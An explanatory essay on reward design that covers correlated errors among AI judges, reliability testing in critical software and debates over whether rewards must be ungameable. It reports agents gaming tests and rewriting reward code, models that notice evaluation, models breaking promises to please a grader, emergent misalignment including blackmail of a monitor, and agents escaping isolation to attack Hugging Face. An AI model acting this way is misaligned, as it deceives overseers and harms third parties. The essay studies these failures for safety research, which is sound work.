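An ensemble needs members whose errors are independent, but language models can make correlated errors even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this correlation on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even from different companies. A developer who replaces every judge with a stronger one may therefore get fewer errors but a higher correlation among those that remain.

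*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of independent votes among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the study took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

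Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step had a similar effect. Some of the supposed errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number for all nine models was also only 2.0 on a test of choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to a reward model's task. On that test, the panel scored 92.7% and the best single judge scored 95.5%.

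The effective number of judges doesn't show how often they are all wrong at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. Their effective number is three, however often they all err together. All three are wrong on an eighth of the questions if their errors are fully independent, on none if the number of wrong judges is always zero or two, and on a quarter if it is always one or three.

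Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this problem is general and measures its size. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026, all failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems that every model failed. A vote among the models cannot get such problems right, because none of them gave the correct answer. When a reward combines scores from several judges, the cases in which every judge is wrong matter most, because training can exploit them whichever rule combines the scores.

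### When diversity helps

By the formula, two judges with uncorrelated errors count as 2 independent judges, slightly more than 100 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A developer with money for more judges should therefore spend it on making their errors less alike. Different pretraining helped a little in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but the ensemble members still learned from the same human comparisons. Collecting comparisons from different raters, on different outputs and with different instructions, addresses errors in the data. Judges from different companies can still make similar errors, so the developer has to measure the correlation. As with a single reward model, the developer should measure it on outputs from a policy trained against the ensemble.

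A different kind of check can help more than another learned judge. In the Countdown task, five copies of the editable test would all return "True" after the model rewrote the file. A checker that the model could not edit, and that used the original numbers and target, would reject both exploits. An exact verifier and a learned judge also tend to have different weaknesses. Confident prose can mislead the judge but does not affect the verifier, which cannot assess qualities such as clarity. They can still share an error if both depend on the same faulty description of the task, as the coding agents' programs did.

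How a developer combines learned judges with a verifier also matters. Suppose the reward is the average of five judges and one verifier, all scoring from 0 to 1. A wrong answer that earns 1 from every judge and 0 from the verifier averages 0.83. A correct answer that earns 0.7 from every judge and 1 from the verifier averages 0.75, so training would favour the wrong one. If the developer gives no reward to answers that fail the verifier and uses the judges only to rank the rest, the judges' shared error can no longer help a wrong answer outscore a correct one. The verifier then has to be correct, because one that rejects good answers would remove them from training entirely.

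Many tasks have no exact verifier, so people are the natural outside check. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate favours people somewhat, because human votes also defined the correct answers.

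## Testing limits and assurance levels in critical software

A verifier is a program, so it can contain mistakes. Engineers who write software for aircraft and chemical plants have to decide how much evidence a program needs before lives can depend on it. They can't give the program a safety factor or test it long enough to prove that dangerous failures are rare enough.

### Why a program has no safety factor

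A beam that can carry twice its expected load can also carry every smaller load, so extra steel protects against a range of unexpected loads. But in a program, a tiny change in an input can turn a correct result into a complete failure. A 16-bit signed integer, for example, can hold 32,767 but not 32,768. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a larger number in such an integer. The same code had worked on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number within range. The backup computer ran the same code and failed in the same way.

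Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give another example. Some critical programs stop doing their critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. If a customer gives such a program the same inputs it has handled for years plus that one combination, it will keep failing, even though its inputs are almost identical to those in its successful history.

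Programmers keep reserves of memory and processor time to handle heavy demand, but these reserves don't protect against a wrong instruction. A larger integer would have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, but a programmer would have had to find the fault first to know which number needed one.

### Grades set by consequence

Standards for critical software govern how people develop and check a program. The main one for airliners is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and what each failure would do to the people on board. The worst outcome a program could contribute to determines its assurance level. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developers must meet, and how many of those must be checked by someone other than the author of the work.

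| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which independent | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous, with a few serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, with possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
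| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The requirements in the last column affect which mistakes testers find. Suppose a program should release the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, if the pilot has selected them and at least one of two sensors detects the ground. The programmer mistakenly requires both sensors. One test with all three conditions true runs every statement, and a second with all three false covers the other outcome of the decision, but the faulty program passes both. At level A, testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they must try one sensor without the other, which reveals the mistake.

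Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. DO-178C doesn't claim that level A software achieves this or any other failure rate. In building codes, by contrast, stricter categories have higher target reliabilities, which engineers can at least calculate.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical limits on the failure rate for each of its grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The table shows the limits for functions that operate continuously, and how long a system would have to run without failure to demonstrate each limit with 95% confidence.

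| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,200 |

These limits apply to a whole safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a reactor overheats. Oddly, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, the standard gives the function's software the same level, and with it a reliability requirement, but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets that requirement. The standard recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated the reliability adequately, although they think it should be routine.

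If engineers can't separate the critical part of a program from the rest, IEC 61508 requires the whole program to meet the critical part's safety integrity level.

### How long a test would have to last

The hours in the table come from a short calculation. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is exp(−λt). To rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free run that a program with that rate would complete only 5% of the time:

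exp(−λt) = 0.05, which gives t ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one in a billion hours, t is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years on one unit.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Even if the system exactly meets this requirement, testers should expect to wait 10 billion hours for its first failure, which is over a million years on one computer or 114 years on 10,000.

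Programs become more reliable as people find and repair bugs, but extrapolating that trend does not make it practical to test to the required reliability. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair divided the probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

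Engineers want to use computers in life-critical systems but can't show by experiment that the computers are reliable enough, a problem Butler and Finelli called a "terrible bind". Engineers must either lower the reliability requirement or stop relying on experiments to prove that a system meets it.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an assessor should believe after a failure-free test. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, then the chance that a program will survive another t hours after s hours without failure is

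s / (s + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion. An assessor who is confident of the billion hours after a 1,000-hour test must have been almost as confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini thought that good development practice and mathematical proof could justify some prior confidence, but not enough to support a claim of a billion hours.

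### Where testing can give a number

The impossibility result applies to extremely low failure rates, but many useful requirements are less demanding. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers should measure software reliability where they can, because an unrealistic guess can misdirect their effort.

In the argument's example system, a program and a mechanical device back each other up, and a third part has no backup. The device fails with probability 1 in 100 and the third part with probability 1 in 100,000. One common practice is to assume that software practically never fails. Nearly all the risk then comes from the third part, so engineers will try to improve it. But if the evidence supports only a failure probability of 1 in 100 for the program, and the program and device fail independently, both fail with probability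 1 in 10,000, which is about ten times the risk from the third part.

Small programs can be tested exhaustively. Ashmore describes an automated system that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it could try every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no inputs, about 134 million cases, in under four hours. A complete test needs no statistics, although it can't show that the requirements were right. For larger programs, 4.61 million successful tests would give 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a million.

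That arithmetic is valid only under conditions that engineers often fail to check. Ladkin and Littlewood require the runs to be statistically independent, the testers to detect every failure, and the future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as the tested ones. Their maintenance-mode example shows why a close match is not enough. Hidden dependencies can also invalidate the result. In one assessment, a developer said that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors turned on a jammer.

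### Counting clean episodes

In reward testing, an episode (one complete attempt at a task) can take the place of an hour of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a policy exploits its reward in fewer than one episode in a million, a developer needs about 3 million independent episodes without an exploit. If each episode costs a dollar to run and check, the test costs $3 million. Testing to a limit of one in a billion would cost $3 billion. If one of the 3 million episodes contains an exploit, the developer can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6 in a million.

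These figures hold only if the developer catches every exploit. If reviewers catch only half of them, the test needs twice as many episodes. The proxy reward can't be used to detect exploits, because an exploit is by definition behavior that it scores too highly.

Test results from one policy also don't apply to a different policy. In the earlier example of a KL penalty, an exploit rose from one in a million outputs to about 2%, so a developer could run 3 million episodes on the starting policy without seeing an exploit that the trained policy uses about once in every 50.

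A policy can also start cheating without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When given a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The cheating rate of agents tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave in a team.

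### Published cheating rates

Current agents cheat far more often than once in a million episodes, at least on tests designed to measure cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%) and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

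Even the lowest of these rates is 8,000 times one in a million. But Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than randomly sampling what people ask agents to do, so the rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models on the same tasks.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how hard the tasks are and how carefully someone checks the runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction not to cheat, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, compared with 3.4% of successful runs in an earlier study. A strict warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute also caught all five models it tested on such tasks cheating, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin,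 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A model can have no failures on one test and a substantial failure rate on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with very difficult hacking tasks in which a model could get an answer more easily by attacking a forbidden target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In simulated office work, however, GPT-6 Astra still caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in 3.4% of runs. OpenAI warns that the zero rate on the hacking test does not establish that the model would respect every limit in real use.

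A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. The AI news publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is "remarkably aware of being evaluated", which raises the concern that it may be pretending to behave well. If so, test episodes differ from real ones in a way that affects the result, and running more tests does not satisfy the condition of identical inputs.

### Achiam and Byrnes on specifications

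All these methods require someone to define what counts as a failure. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He said many people worried about AI catastrophe were making a serious mistake by rejecting those practices. In 2022 Achiam called for a specification hundreds of pages long, setting out the behaviour and error tolerances required in each area of application.

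In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an engineering research company where he used to work. Engineers there built sensors and guidance systems that had to work the first time. They knew exactly what each device should do and in what conditions. They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they checked those predictions against detailed measurements.

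Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. An AGI that founded and ran a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of. In 1994 no one could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, since the idea didn't exist.

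Byrnes argues that if a specification only lists what a system must not do, a capable system held to the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system reliably follows the spirit of the rules, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well. Training on a proxy reward creates the same loophole problem.

Byrnes considers the practices of high-reliability engineering the minimum needed for AGI, because a serious mistake may be impossible to undo once AGIs can act freely in the world. Nobody yet knows how to apply these practices to AGI, and Byrnes counts this against the companies racing to build it.

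Readers of the post disagreed about how much could be done sooner. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should handle medical questions or requests about weapons, and keep extending them. Another proposed aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be very reliable there and still crash at high speed in cold rain. A third reader suggested Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify unacceptable outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them, without prescribing everything the system should do.

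Byrnes has the stronger argument about an agent whose future tasks nobody can list. But most reward functions score tasks that their designers have chosen, and for those a list of unacceptable outcomes is possible and necessary. Without one, reviewers can't agree on what counts as an exploit, so an exploit rate has no clear meaning. The loophole problem is worst when the list is part of the reward. Developers can instead enforce some of the rules through file permissions and network controls, which an agent can't bypass with a persuasive answer alone.

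### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation engineers face a similar problem with neural networks. DO-178C relies on tracing each part of a program to a written requirement, but a network's behaviour depends on parameters that nobody wrote by hand. The rules on test coverage don't help much either. Running a network is mostly multiplication and addition, so testing one input can exercise nearly every line of code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next.

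In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee limited the first version to models that learn from labelled examples before installation and stay fixed in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise separates "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" ones.

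Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and detect inputs outside them. Developers can therefore specify the model's environment even when nobody can specify every correct output. The agency left reinforcement learning for later work.

Safety properties can be proved mathematically for some small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks in an experimental collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Reward models for language often have billions of parameters, and nobody has a formal description of a good answer comparable to those safety properties.

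Engineers can also put a simple program in charge of a complicated one. ASTM F3269, a standard for drones, describes a monitor that switches to a basic backup controller when a complex controller approaches an unsafe state. Most of the safety evidence then concerns the monitor and backup, which are small enough to check thoroughly. The same arrangement suits an AI agent if developers can recognise dangerous actions without judging the quality of the agent's work.

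### Grading rewards by consequence

Reward designers can borrow the central idea of these standards and demand more evidence where an exploit could do more harm. The allowable exploit rate is roughly

tolerable loss / (number of episodes × loss per exploit)

Reducing the damage an exploit can do is much easier than proving that the reward has no rare exploits. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a month and its operator can accept an average loss of $10,000 a month. If each exploit costs $10 to put right, the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 episodes without an exploit are enough to demonstrate it. If an exploit can destroy a database worth $10 million, the acceptable rate is one in a billion, and demonstrating it would take 3 billion clean episodes, or 250 years of normal use. A protected backup that cuts the loss to $1,000 raises the acceptable rate to 1 in 100,000, which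 takes 300,000 clean episodes to demonstrate.

User reports suggest that harm varies enough to make such grading worthwhile. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted by severity. The complaints are unverified and cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides reward hacking, so their shares don't show how likely each kind of harm is. The last column below suggests what a developer might require at each grade.

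| Severity | Share of reports | Suggested requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% | Good average results on sampled outputs |
| Recoverable loss | 38.1% | A measured exploit rate, repeated after further training |
| Real cost to recover | 17.1% | An independent verifier and a deliberate search for exploits |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% | Controls outside the reward that block the action or require human approval |

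The requirements move from the typical-case standard towards the worst-case standard, and only the last grade assumes that the reward will fail. Statistical testing is also least useful at that grade, because the acceptable failure rate may be too low to demonstrate.

A developer should set a task's grade by what the agent could reach and change, including through failures of its isolation, rather than by the task's purpose. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A wrong answer on the test would have harmed nobody, but the attempts to cheat damaged Hugging Face's security. Grading the test by its purpose would have understated the risk, and the managers of the X-15 made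 a similar mistake about the wingtip experiment.

Tolerance for minor errors also depends on someone noticing and correcting them. A coding agent that writes a visibly broken program causes less trouble than one that hides a fault behind a passing test, even if both faults would take an hour to repair. Christiano's argument about low-stakes decisions likewise depends on errors being noticed and corrected.

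A harder problem arises when developers train one policy on many tasks. They might accept a weak reward for puzzles and use a strict one for work on bank accounts, but the same network learns from both. In Vaid's experiments, cheating carried over to a new problem without further training. Faisal reports Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A weak reward for a harmless task can therefore lead to dangerous behaviour on other tasks.

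IEC 61508's rule for inseparable software gives a sensible default. Unless developers can show that cheating on low-stakes tasks doesn't spread to other tasks, they should hold every reward used to train a policy to the standard required for that policy's most dangerous use. They can be more lenient with a separate model that handles only low-stakes tasks and has no access to anything else.

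## Whether a reward used as reinforcement must be ungameable

Holding every reward to the standard required for a policy's most dangerous use takes a lot of work, and it may be unnecessary if most of a reward's flaws never affect the learner. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a reward does not have to withstand a perfect optimiser, because training does not produce one. Later experiments support part of this argument, but they also show that the exploits a learner finds can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, and that training only on correct answers can make a model cheat more.

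### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* sets out the reinforcement view, in which reward strengthens whatever computation preceded it and need not become the learner's goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network was recognising rubbish and moving the arm, so the update strengthens those computations but not plans for getting the button pressed, which played no part. If the robot later learns what the button does, its training will not have given it a motive to seize the button.

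Turner then argues that a reward can safely be wrong about exploits the learner never tries, because training cannot reinforce them. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the highest-reward policy, but they assume that it takes every action into account. If a reward function gave an enormous score for taking drugs on the far side of the world, an algorithm that met this assumption would eventually send the agent there. Real systems don't explore like that, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

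One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training room is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly want other things.

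Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the essay, Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. Turner later limited this claim to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. Developers commonly use such algorithms to train language models.

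A learner is more likely to try an exploit the longer it trains, which weakens the argument that many worst-case verdicts are irrelevant because they concern untried exploits. If an exploit appears in one output in a million, a training run of 100,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of including it, and a run of 5 million has about a 99% chance. Reinforcing one exploit can also make the learner more likely to try a similar one for the first time.

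### Robust grading

Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticises a strategy for building safe AI. Developers first write a score that very precisely captures what they want, which Turner calls robust grading. They then train an AI on this score and try to make it care about nothing else. The score has to meet the worst-case standard against an AI that is looking for errors in it.

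Turner considers such a score extremely hard to build. Suppose developers want diamonds and train an AI to care about an expert's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The AI will then look for plans that raise the estimate, including plans that fool the expert. Turner is 95% confident that any such evaluator can be fooled, because there are so many possible plans and a superintelligent AI would be searching them. The developers then have to defend themselves against an adversary they created. An AI that cared about diamonds themselves would have no reason to fool its own judgement, since that would lead to fewer diamonds.

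Turner views a reward as a chisel, which can shape a statue without resembling it. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. This reward describes the trainer's aim poorly, since a dog could maximise it without ever standing up, but it works because it is one stage of training. Turner also quotes David Udell's comparison with bringing up children. Parents do not design a childhood in which every incentive would stay harmless however cleverly the child pursued it.

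Turner's main evidence comes from humans. Anyone who can reach the brain's reward circuitry can easily exploit it. A 1986 journal article describes a woman who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain and found that stimulating it was intensely pleasurable. She spent whole days doing so and neglected her family and her health. Yet people with the same kind of circuitry usually come to care about friends, families and principles.

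This evidence supports a more limited conclusion than Turner draws. Most people can't stimulate their reward circuitry directly, but a coding agent can often edit its own tests. Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do, and a footnote compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib. So even on the reinforcement view, developers have to keep known exploits out of reach early in training.

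### Replies from Shah and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that an agent devoted to an evaluator's score would exploit the evaluator's mistakes. But Shah doubted that giving an agent its own values avoids the problem, because training can instil the wrong values. Suppose developers once reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, mistaking the pictures for real diamonds. The agent may come to favour plans that produce pictures, and if it is very capable, it will pursue them as effectively as an agent devoted to the score would pursue a high score.

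Turner contrasted a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants his mother to judge that he works hard. Only the second has a reason to deceive her. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't instead get a child who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. A person's liking for sweets consists of many small influences on decisions, and the person would still like sweets after losing a few of them. Shah answered that the danger comes from influences that point at the wrong thing, rather than from a few missing ones.

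Steven Byrnes thought that Turner had only hidden the conflict. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, what the programmer considers an exploit will look to the AI like an ingenious way to make diamonds. An evaluator with the wrong definition of a diamond leads to the same result. Byrnes also suggested that Turner's objections apply mainly to simple evaluators that nobody updates. After further discussion with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and explained that the objections were to agents whose main or only aim is an evaluator's output. An agent may still use an evaluator to choose between a few plans.

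Shah's objection and Turner's argument concern different errors. In Shah's example, the developers mistakenly reward pictures of diamonds, whereas the exploits in Turner's argument are never tried and so never produce an update. Errors in the reward may therefore be tolerable for behaviour that the learner never reaches during training, but they remain dangerous for behaviour it tries, even if it never cares about reward itself.

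### Evidence that models pursue reward

Some critics reject the premise that trained agents won't pursue reward. A cognitive neuroscientist commenting on Turner's essay argued that it doesn't apply to the systems people should worry about. On this view, an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward is pursuing reward, and it will do so more accurately as it becomes more capable. Another commenter objected that many highly intelligent people give up pleasure for what they value most.

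In a later post, Turner distinguished two kinds of behaviour that people call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that computes it. Turner considers nearly all the cases observed in language models to be specification gaming. On that view, the spread of reward hacking does not refute the 2022 essay, which did not rule out specification gaming. Claude edited its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment designed to lead it step by step towards doing so.

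Turner withdrew one of the original arguments, that an agent forms its main goals before it knows what reward is, as people do. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that tampers with its reward signal and chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time.

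Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models adjust their behaviour to what they believe the grader (the process that scores them) rewards, which is a weaker form of the critics' claim. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

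The team used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also grew in similar tests with harmless preferences about coding style. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, sensitivity changed comparatively little during training.

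These results don't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise also completes the task, and the method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. In one transcript that comes closer to Turner's definition, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The team chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how common such behaviour is.

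Even this weaker kind of reward-seeking undermines the argument about untried exploits, because a model that reasons about its grader can find exploits that it would almost never produce by chance. It is also a problem for the typical-case standard, since a reward-seeking model behaves well in training wherever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a perfect grader might not be enough, because the model could still behave badly where nothing grades it or where the grader no longer has power over it.

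### Rewarded hacks and wider misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reported that reward hacking can have a similar effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about possible hacks, through prompts or invented documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims.

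*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the same problem without reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models to imitate an assistant that cheats in short conversations, many of them unrelated to computers. The models then cheated on new tasks, including some more serious ones, and some of the models also became misaligned in other ways.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies: preventing the hacking, adding more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The third is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) used instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". Developers remove the instruction before people use the model. The idea is that if a model cheats because the prompt permits it, training is less likely to change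 how the model behaves without permission.

Three groups outside Anthropic have since trained models to reward hack and looked for wider misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, report their work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*; Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*; and Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

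| Study | Models | How they learned of the hacks | Wider misconduct | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Prompts, documents or both | Inconsistent | No clear benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts, with added documents in some runs | Clear increase | Prevented the increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Their own exploration | Almost none | Only a reversed version, with no effect |

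Jose and Stastny used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures. Eight came from simulated conversations that another model judged. The other two were scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Five runs without a remedy scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, models hacked but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Repairing the tests also kept misalignment low.

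Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model before reward training, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of hacking and defended this view in debates. But after reward training, the models given these documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even the best of them did worse than every model trained without the documents. In a separate test, documents linking reward hackers with a particular style of moral reasoning made the trained hackers reason that way. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could create a new association but could not override the existing one between hacking and misconduct. Developers therefore can't use a model's stated opinions to judge how it will respond to later training.

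Golechha and colleagues got less consistent results. The model from one Olmo 7B run framed the colleague 65% of the time but averaged only 12.8% misconduct across six tests. Some of the increase in misconduct may not have come from hacking, because a control model that couldn't hack also drifted slightly towards misconduct. Among the six prompts they compared, misconduct in the blackmail and framing scenarios was highest with inoculation prompts. They ran this comparison with a KL penalty, which they later suspected had weakened the whole effect.

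Yudelson and Ivanov trained their models on a wider variety of exploits. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, and it learned to replace the computer's command interpreter with a dummy program that always reported success. The models also hacked more on unfamiliar tasks and found some exploits that the experimenters had not expected. But they showed almost no misconduct on Anthropic's six tests, except on one that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Telling GPT-OSS that hacking was evil while still rewarding it for hacking did not change this result.

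Training both models to imitate insecure code did make them broadly misaligned, so they were not immune. One hypothesis is that a model comes to see itself as a cheat if it learns a few universal tricks, but not if it learns many different ones, which it treats only as tools. Another is that documents about reward hacking encourage a model to associate it with malice. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may also have been too weak.

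A model can change in important ways without showing malice. Apollo Research applied its test to reward hackers that Redwood Research had built from the same two starting models. In a test of coding style, the GPT-OSS hacker's behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points depending on what it believed the grader wanted, compared with 33 points for the original model. The Kimi hacker changed much less.

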